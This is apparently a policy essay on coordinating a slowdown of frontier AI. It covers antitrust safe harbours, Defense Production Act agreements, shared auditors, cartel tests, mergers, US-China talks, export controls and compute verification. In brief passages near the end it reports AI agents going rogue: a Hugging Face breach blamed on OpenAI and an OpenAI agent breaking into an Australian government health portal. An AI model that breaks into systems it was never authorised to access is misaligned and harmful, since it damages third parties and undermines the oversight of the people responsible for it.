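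Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a 90-day waiting period. Under the bill:

1. They would send the head of the antitrust division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could begin the same day, because the bill requires no approval and sets no waiting time.
2. If subscribers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. "Exclusive" allows only an insubstantial part of the action to serve other purposes.
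3. If they failed to prove it, ordinary antitrust law would apply, including triple damages.
4. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase the covered risks overall.

This gives companies less certainty than the word "exemption" suggests. A case like Buist v. Anthropic could still reach discovery, when plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and an email about how much a delay would save on computing could damage the defence. Congress went further in 2004, while young doctors were suing over the system that matches them with hospitals. It declared the matching lawful and barred plaintiffs from using it as evidence in federal antitrust cases.

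Senator Jim Banks's office says in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the bill's text applies that prohibition only to information sharing, not to agreed delays. An agreement on prices would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. The gap matters more for boycotts, because companies could agree to withhold a model from some group of customers and call it a limit on dangerous use.

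An earlier draft gave the government more control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Bob Latta offered to the annual defence bill in June, required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could itself have ended the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, a judge decides, which is better for companies that fear political interference. Their fear is reasonable, given that, according to Clubic, a journalist reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said Trump would have the final say on any AI policy.

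Tim Schnabel's Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, bases its case for the bill largely on a precedent from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cyber-threat information. Companies still hesitated, and in December 2015 Congress passed a law protecting them. Members of the institute recount this history in the Just Security article. The precedent supports the first half of the bill but is weak support for the second, because the 2015 law protected companies that shared information and helped each other, and did not mention slowing down a product.

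Some evidence suggests that antitrust concerns prevent AI developers from cooperating. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of these concerns its members had "not had a conversation" about how to counter distillation. He also said the American lead over foreign models had once been 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to shrink it to four to six months. If joint action recovered half of that loss, the United States would gain four to six months in which it could slow down without falling behind. However, Meserole speaks for the companies that want legal protection, and distillation caused only part of the loss.

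The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By late November, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the dispute over that bill was about chip exports. The separate safe-harbour bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Schiff could then reintroduce his as a member of the new Democratic majority.

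### The Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, might already permit an agreed slowdown. It allows the President, or an official he chooses, to bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement". He must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government official chairs the meetings, and a full record is kept. The Attorney General must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.

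Companies that follow a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, unless their purpose was to break antitrust law. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let manufacturers and distributors coordinate medical supplies. It held its public meeting in May, and the agreement took effect in August.

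Using the Act has a clear advantage over the safe-harbour bill because the government examines the agreement before it starts. But presidents have used the Act to increase supplies of things such as masks or tanker capacity. An agreement to produce less AI would be a new use, and opponents might persuade a court that the Act doesn't allow it. It would also depend on a President who believes the country is safer if its AI companies slow down. According to Clubic, Trump has written that whoever masters AI wins.

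### Talks with an official in the room

If the government won't approve an agreement between the companies, it could at least host their discussions. An official could set the agenda, keep minutes and stop anyone who began discussing prices or release dates. The companies could also jointly ask the government for a rule, since the law generally protects lobbying.

A government official's presence at talks between developers would not make their agreement legal. In the 1930s, large oil companies jointly bought surplus petrol to keep prices up, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. Government talks are therefore useful mainly as a step towards something with legal force, such as a regulation or a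 Defense Production Act agreement.

### The shared auditor

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to coordinate without a direct pact. Several developers would hire the same auditor to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the auditor notifies the others, who pause similar work. Everyone studies the danger, and each developer resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

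Each developer formally has a contract only with the auditor, but the hub-and-spoke problem remains if each signed because it knew the others would.

In a weaker version, the auditor would publish each result and each developer would decide for itself what to do. This would be much safer legally, but developers would not have committed to anything. A developer that learns of a rival's dangerous model might pause, or it might see a chance to take the lead.

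Sharing one auditor would also stop developers from shopping around for a lenient one. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel found that test stations facing more competition were more lenient. AI evaluators who compete for access to laboratories could face similar pressure. But a single auditor's mistakes would affect every developer it audits. It might also have too few staff, since METR's embedded team at Anthropic had only six people in October.

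### The dispute over an exemption

The two sides often mean different things by an exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, writes that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for shared tests would be narrow, but companies hardly need it. Agreeing on the pace of development does require an exemption, which would permit the kind of agreement on output that antitrust law most firmly forbids.

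This helps explain why Altman could say that companies need not wait, and he was right if he meant safety checks. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. His second claim is much more doubtful, because it assumes that a developer can be careful and still compete with rivals that aren't. The racing models give good reasons to think this is often false.

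Others think an exemption would be harmful as well as unnecessary. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that big companies want barriers against newcomers. Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Republican senators attacked the idea on 15 September.

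Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opposes any antitrust exemption, consistent with his long-standing view that the largest technology companies are already too powerful. In 2021 he proposed banning acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" but still want structured talks on AI safety.

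Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, and thought guidance would be easier to amend or withdraw. But this also makes guidance less dependable for companies considering a long commitment, and the agencies withdrew their last guidelines without replacing them. Another expert opposed an exemption on the grounds that developers lack the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance instead. A business lobby chose these experts and did not name them, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

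The bill has a varied group of supporters, including Google, the Heritage Foundation, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and Gail Slater, who led the antitrust division earlier in Trump's term. Many of their endorsements mention theft and shared threats, but few mention agreed delays, so it isn't clear how many would support the bill as a way to slow AI.

### How to tell a slowdown from a cartel

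Whether the agreement would be profitable even if it did nothing for safety is a better test of Sacks's charge than the developers' motives. Motives are hard to judge because a sincere safety agreement and a cartel could both begin with rivals promising to do less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-month halt saves each developer $5 billion in training costs but costs it $1 billion in sales to developers outside the agreement. Each gains $4 billion even if the halt does nothing to reduce risk, so a judge should be suspicious of their motives. If each instead lost $6 billion in sales, it would be $1 billion worse off, and companies that cared only about money wouldn't sign. Requiring members to spend their savings on safety research and publish the results would also remove most of the profit.

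A sham would probably restrict what customers can buy, since scarcity keeps prices up, while leaving the companies' own research alone. It would have no clear end, and its safety standard would be easy for members to meet and hard for newcomers. Several conditions would make this difficult to hide:

- The limit applies to internal use and training as well as to public release.
- It names a capability, and a developer that produces the required safety evidence can resume at once.
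- Any developer can take the test on the same terms as the founding members.
- An outside evaluator sees internal records and can publish what it finds.
- Members report their prices and safety spending to the government, and the agreement expires unless somebody independent renews it.

The right to resume early would make unnecessary delay especially easy to detect. In 1964, California exposed the American carmakers' delay by approving pollution devices from independent manufacturers. Similarly, an AI developer that met the safety standard months before the others would show that they could have gone faster. If members tried to stop it from releasing its model, it would be fairly clear that they wanted to limit competition.

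The Senate bill contains few of these conditions. It requires advance notice and a safety purpose, but no outside evaluator, expiry date or access for newcomers. It also keeps the notice secret from the public. If the companies prove their good faith, the Attorney General can stop an agreement only by showing that it increases the covered risks. A good-faith agreement would therefore still be allowed even if it achieved nothing and cost customers billions. Adding public notice, a time limit and independent checks would address much of the concern about cartels without preventing a real slowdown.

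Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an existing collaboration, already raises some of these questions. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. According to aicentral, an article in the antitrust publication ProMarket argued in April that this arrangement could violate Section 1. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible reason to restrict a dangerous model, but members also gain a commercial advantage over companies that Anthropic leaves out.

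Price competition makes a lasting cartel unlikely for now. Chinese developers sell or give away models only months behind the American ones, and customers could switch to them if American prices rose.

### Stakes and cloud partnerships

Structural reform would change who owns and supplies AI developers. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, own stakes in Anthropic. A January 2025 FTC staff report found that such deals gave the investors consultation and control rights and required the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services.

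U.S. antitrust agencies can challenge a company's stake in an AI developer under the Clayton Act if it may substantially lessen competition. In November 2024, after winning a case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic argued that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing possible unintended consequences. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and decided it had no grounds for a full merger investigation of any of them.

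Cutting the ties between a laboratory and an investor could slow the laboratory if it depended on that investor for money and chips. This would have mattered much more in 2023. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, and OpenAI can raise tens of billions of dollars from other investors. Both also buy computing from several suppliers. Forcing an investor to sell its shares might therefore have no effect on the size of a laboratory's next training run.

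Barring AI companies from owning stakes in their rivals could make the race worse. A company that owns part of its rival loses less when the rival wins, which lowers e, the measure of enmity in the 2013 racing model. For two teams with μ = 1 and no stakes in each other, e = 1 and each chooses a precaution level of 0.5. If each held a stake that made the other's safe win worth 20% as much as its own, e would fall to 0.8, precautions would rise to 0.625, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 37.5%. This is the opposite of what critics of these partnerships might expect. The real effect is probably smaller, since Alphabet doesn't choose Google DeepMind's safety precautions by calculating the value of its Anthropic shares.

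Some good reasons to oppose the partnerships, such as high prices for cloud computing or too much power in a few companies, are unrelated to the pace of AI development. They don't show that separating the companies would reduce the risk from frontier AI.

### Break-ups

A court can break up a company that has illegally obtained or kept a monopoly, but the process is very slow. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split up in 1984. The department sued Google over search in 2020, won in 2024, and in 2025 failed to persuade the judge to order the sale of the Chrome browser. If AI abilities double every four months, they would double 15 times during five years of litigation. Also, no frontier developer clearly has a monopoly in AI, since different companies keep taking the lead.

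Congress could order a break-up by statute, which might be faster. Suppose it split one laboratory into two, each with half the computing power. If the computing power used for frontier models quadruples every year, each half would be about six months behind where the whole would have been. The split would cause this delay only once and would leave one more competitor. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both suggest that extra competitors lead to fewer precautions.

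A break-up could still help if a dominant company's recklessness were the main danger, or if smaller companies were easier to regulate. Some people also fear that one company will control the most powerful AI, even if that AI is safe. For them, an extra competitor may be worth some added risk of an accident.

### Permitting mergers

A merger would solve the legal problem of coordination. Under *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a company can't conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary. If Anthropic bought OpenAI, the combined company could lawfully pause all its training.

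Current law makes such a merger difficult. The agencies' 2023 guidelines measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises this total by more than 100, to a level above 1,800. If two of five equal companies merged, the total would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, exceeding both limits.

The safety benefit would depend on which companies merged. In the version of the 2013 model where everyone can see each developer's capability, three developers might have capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6. With e = 1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.05, which is its lead over the runner-up. If the top two merge, the lead becomes at least 0.3 and precautions can rise to the same level. If the second and third merge without becoming more capable, the lead and the level of precautions stay the same.

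Evidence on whether mergers slow research is mixed. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated in 2021 that 5–7% of the pharmaceutical acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down a competing drug project for profit, not for safety. But in the closest AI example, Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and its chief executive said the change would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

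A merged laboratory would have more researchers and chips, so it could move faster, and its leaders might want to if Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer were still close behind. To count on a merger for safety, regulators would have to attach conditions, such as a limit on training or permanent outside evaluators. Most of the safety benefit would come from those conditions. If the government can impose them on a merged company, it may be able to impose them on separate companies too, without creating a large company that is hard to break up later.

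## What the United States and China have agreed and what each wants

Changes to American competition law would not bind Chinese developers. The American companies would therefore lose their lead in a long slowdown unless the two governments limited developers in both countries. By early December 2026 the governments had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to anything that slows AI development.

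### A ladder of possible agreements

The least demanding agreements would cost each country almost nothing, while the most demanding would make both give up something they value.

| Agreement | What each government would do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Warn the other about serious AI accidents or attacks | Agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
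| Shared testing methods | Explain how it tests models before release | Planned, according to the United States |
| Forbidden uses | Promise not to use AI for certain purposes | A 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and an unwritten one on military decisions |
| Notice of large training runs | Tell the other before a developer starts one | None |
| Limits on capability or compute | Stop its developers from passing an agreed level | None |

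A hotline and shared tests of AI models would be useful to the United States and China even if both were developing AI as fast as they could. Neither country wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack, which a hotline could help prevent, and a good test protects whichever country runs it. But if a government shares its tests of whether a model can design weapons, it reveals some of what it knows about weapons.

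Notice of training runs would be a bigger step. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Notice wouldn't slow anyone down by itself, but in Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, rivals find it easier to pace themselves when neither can build a lead in secret. Each side's spies would also know when to look. Only a limit on capability or compute would slow AI directly, and it would depend most on verification.

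This order is approximate because the uses that an agreement might forbid vary so much. Both countries could probably accept a ban on AI help with biological weapons, which is where Amodei would start. But a ban on AI in cyberattacks would take away a capability their militaries and intelligence services want.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, since neither is known to have planned to give that decision to a machine.

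The Trump administration's talks grew out of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September 2026. The round was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent said he wanted a common view of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state hackers, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

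The White House published the results late the next day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry continued to call the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

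In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Neither government has announced such an exchange. Bessent also warned that the two sides "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

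Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to make sure AI always remains under human control.

The most specific result of the meeting was an agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent described on television the following day. It appears in no written statement, as the U.S. broadcaster VOA points out. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target. A commander might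 satisfy the second by approving an operation in the morning and leaving every targeting decision after that to software.

Centrum.cz notes that China's published account doesn't mention military limits. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

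Trump went further on 20 November and told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

On 21 November a Taiwanese news site, 聯合新聞網, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the dialogue's November round for the 27th, but it is unconfirmed whether the round took place. Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen about AI may have met the September promise of another exchange in November, but it was no substitute for a working session on what counts as an incident. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

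### What the hotline still needs

The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face breach shows how hard that could be. OpenAI came forward only five days after the breach became public. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official answering the hotline before then could have told Beijing very little.

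Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. The United States has no general federal rule requiring companies to report such incidents. California gives large developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline is far too slow for a crisis.

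Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems. A high threshold would keep minor reports from overloading the channel, but it would also exclude milder incidents that could alert both countries to the risk of a worse one.

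A call between the two governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

### The American position

Trump wants the United States to stay ahead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." In Shenzhen he said his country opposed any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it needed watching, according to VOA. Joint guardrails are compatible with these positions if they cover accidents and military use and do not limit the pace of development.

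Bessent similarly thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Asked in September about runaway agents, he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach and that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. The companies, meanwhile, are waiting for the government's help, so neither they nor the government will act unless one side changes its position.

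Some members of Congress want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could impose limits within the United States, but only the President can negotiate them with Xi.

### The Chinese position

China's government talks about human control much more readily than Trump does, but in his reported remarks in September and November, Xi did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for keeping AI under human control and also opposes blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials have for years described American limits on their technology as containment. They would probably see a joint slowdown that began while China was behind as more containment, particularly since Amodei's version has democracies keeping as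 large a lead as they can.

China's stance on nuclear weapons supports this reading. China, Russia and the United States declared in Shenzhen that they would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed three-way arms negotiations as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'. The same argument would apply to a cap on AI while China trails. Cui Fan, a Beijing trade economist quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, which is a fair summary of what Bessent has said.

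Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This comes close to a limit on full recursive self-improvement, although a developer could satisfy it by having a person approve each step.

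Chinese companies have promised less. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments covering areas such as testing and transparency. The commitments resemble the pledges American companies made to the White House in 2023 and do not include a promise to slow down. Developers who are trying to catch up have little commercial reason to want a slower race. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Public statements are only a rough guide to what Chinese researchers think, because openly opposing national policy is risky for them.

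### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of pacing disagree about these controls more than about almost anything else, because the controls could give the United States more room to slow down but could also make China less willing to join in.

The first argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose the American lead is L months, American developers continue at a fraction s of the frontier's normal pace, and Chinese developers advance at a fraction r of it. If r is larger than s, the lead lasts L/(r − s) months. With a lead of 6.5 months, this gives:

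| China's pace (r) | Lead lasts if American developers stop | Lead lasts if they go at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 75% | 8.7 months | 26 months |
| 50% | 13 months | Indefinitely |

Export controls help a gradual slowdown much more than a pause. If controls cut China's pace from 100% to 75%, American developers could work at half pace for 26 months without losing the lead. This would delay them by 13 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. They could stop completely for only about two months longer than without the controls.

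Nobody knows how much the controls reduce r. Liang's complaint suggests they hurt Chinese developers. But on the 80,000 Hours estimates, China trails by only about half a year with a sixteenth of the computing power, so its pace can't depend on chips alone, and copying American models also helps.

Chips and computing power reach China by several routes:

- Nvidia can sell its H200, a chip from 2024, under licence. Bessent says there has been "a paucity of orders", because China is trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.
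- Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted this, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.
- Smugglers bring in chips that the rules forbid. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the number in 2024 at somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

It is hard to tell why Chinese companies have ordered so few H200s, but Beijing seems to prefer to go without some computing power for now so that its own chipmakers have customers. It did the same in 2025, when it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker H20. The orders could also be low because Chinese companies have all the computing they want, which would mean the controls do little, but Liang's complaint and the renting and smuggling make that unlikely. Beijing's approach would slow Chinese AI in the near term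 and make American controls matter less later. Trump made a similar point on 20 November, when he said that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own. His officials have also been divided, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring sales and Bessent more hawkish, according to KJZZ.

The second argument is that a country won't agree to freeze a race it is losing. In the stag hunt described earlier, with a 20% risk of disaster and a mutual pause worth 0 to both sides, each would pause if it thought the other was at least 44% likely to do the same. If a pause also locks China into second place, it might be worth −5 to Beijing, which would then need to be at least 62% confident that the United States would pause. If it were worth −10, the same as losing the race safely, Beijing would gain nothing by agreeing.

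But controls also make racing less attractive to China. If they cut its chance of winning an open race from 50% to 25%, the confidence it needs falls from 62% back to 44%, and the two effects cancel out. I chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't show which effect is larger in reality. They do suggest that controls are most compatible with a deal when they make China doubt that it can win and the deal still offers it something better than permanent second place.

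So far the controls haven't stopped the easier kinds of cooperation. Three days after China objected to the November rules, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. A limit on development would be a much bigger request, and Beijing would probably want the controls eased in return. Chips would be an awkward concession because China could keep using them for years after breaking its promise. Rented computing would be better, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer in a day, but the United States has just restricted China's access to it.

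### How much further the two countries could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has a lead to protect. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", although he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

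Others see room for modest progress. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful when relations are bad, provided it protects sensitive information.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists are talking about hotlines and shared tests, and none of them predicts a limit on development. Events since September slightly support the optimists. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails then, but by 20 November he was promising joint ones. Still, a promise without a written text is weak evidence, and McGuire's limit may well hold for anything that would make either country lose its position in the race.

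The Cold War suggests how long it can take to move from small agreements to limits on major weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If AI abilities double every four months, they would double 27 times in nine years.

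The easier agreements could still help the two countries agree on a limit later. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails when the two sides disagree about the risk of disaster, and governments that exchange test results and incident reports are more likely to reach similar estimates of that risk. A frightening accident could bring their estimates together much faster, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

The talks could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. The officials who run them also handle trade, and the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington already accuses Beijing of failing to ease supplies of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. If the truce fails, He and Bessent may have little time for AI incidents.

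### Other countries

The 1963 test ban is also a useful precedent for how other countries could join a U.S.-China agreement. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped.

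A U.S.-China limit on AI could work similarly for a while, since nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. It would become less effective as training got cheaper. Developers elsewhere could also start from models that American or Chinese companies had already published, avoiding much of the cost of catching up.

A few countries could do a lot to help or harm a pact. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. If Taiwan and the Netherlands refused to supply anyone who exceeded the limit, a breakaway project would struggle to get computing power. Countries with large data centres could undermine the pact by selling computing power to developers who wanted to escape the limit. Trump said on 20 November that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad. This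 would keep more of their computing where Washington can regulate it, but it would give other countries a reason to buy from somebody else.

Countries outside the talks also bear some of the risk. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal, and a U.S.-China hotline would not warn Australia of such an incident. China says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and calls its talks with the United States "an important pathway", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). A UN process would give countries like Australia a say, but it would be slow and could hardly impose a limit on the two leading AI powers unless they had already agreed to one.

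## How a U.S.-China limit could be verified

Suppose the talks went much further than expected, and both governments agreed to bar their developers from training any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a tenth of what today's frontier models take. Each government could enforce the cap at home with ordinary law, but verifying that the other was keeping the agreement would be harder.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Each country has to confirm that the other used its declared chips only as it claimed, and that the other has no large stock of undeclared chips. The second task matters because even a perfect record of declared chips is of little use if the other country has, for example, 30,000 more at a secret site.

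### What a forbidden run would need

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 paper, explains how to estimate the compute somebody has used by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2,900 chips for the same time.

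A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the larger run would take about 290 days. An agreement therefore has to limit both the size of a run and the number of unmonitored chips anyone may keep together.

The main methods of checking differ in what they find, what they give away and how ready they are:

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
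|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | New chips that never reach a declared site | How fast a country is adding computing power, and who owns it | Partly usable now |
| Satellite images | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | Little that it can't already see | In use now |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Some of a country's industrial activity | Usable if utilities cooperate |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Layout, security and perhaps military work | Usable now, but slow |
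| Checks on computation | Forbidden work on declared chips | Potentially model designs and data | Not ready |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever the person chooses to tell | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Chip tracking works best during manufacturing because few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Monitors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived at a declared data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at these sites.

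China would also have to admit monitors to its own chip factories. It is building them partly to escape American controls, and Washington would learn from a full count how well that effort is working.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips would be only 5% of the total, but enough for about 34 clusters of 29,000 chips each. Most are probably scattered among ordinary owners, so a million is a rough upper limit on the number a government could have hidden.

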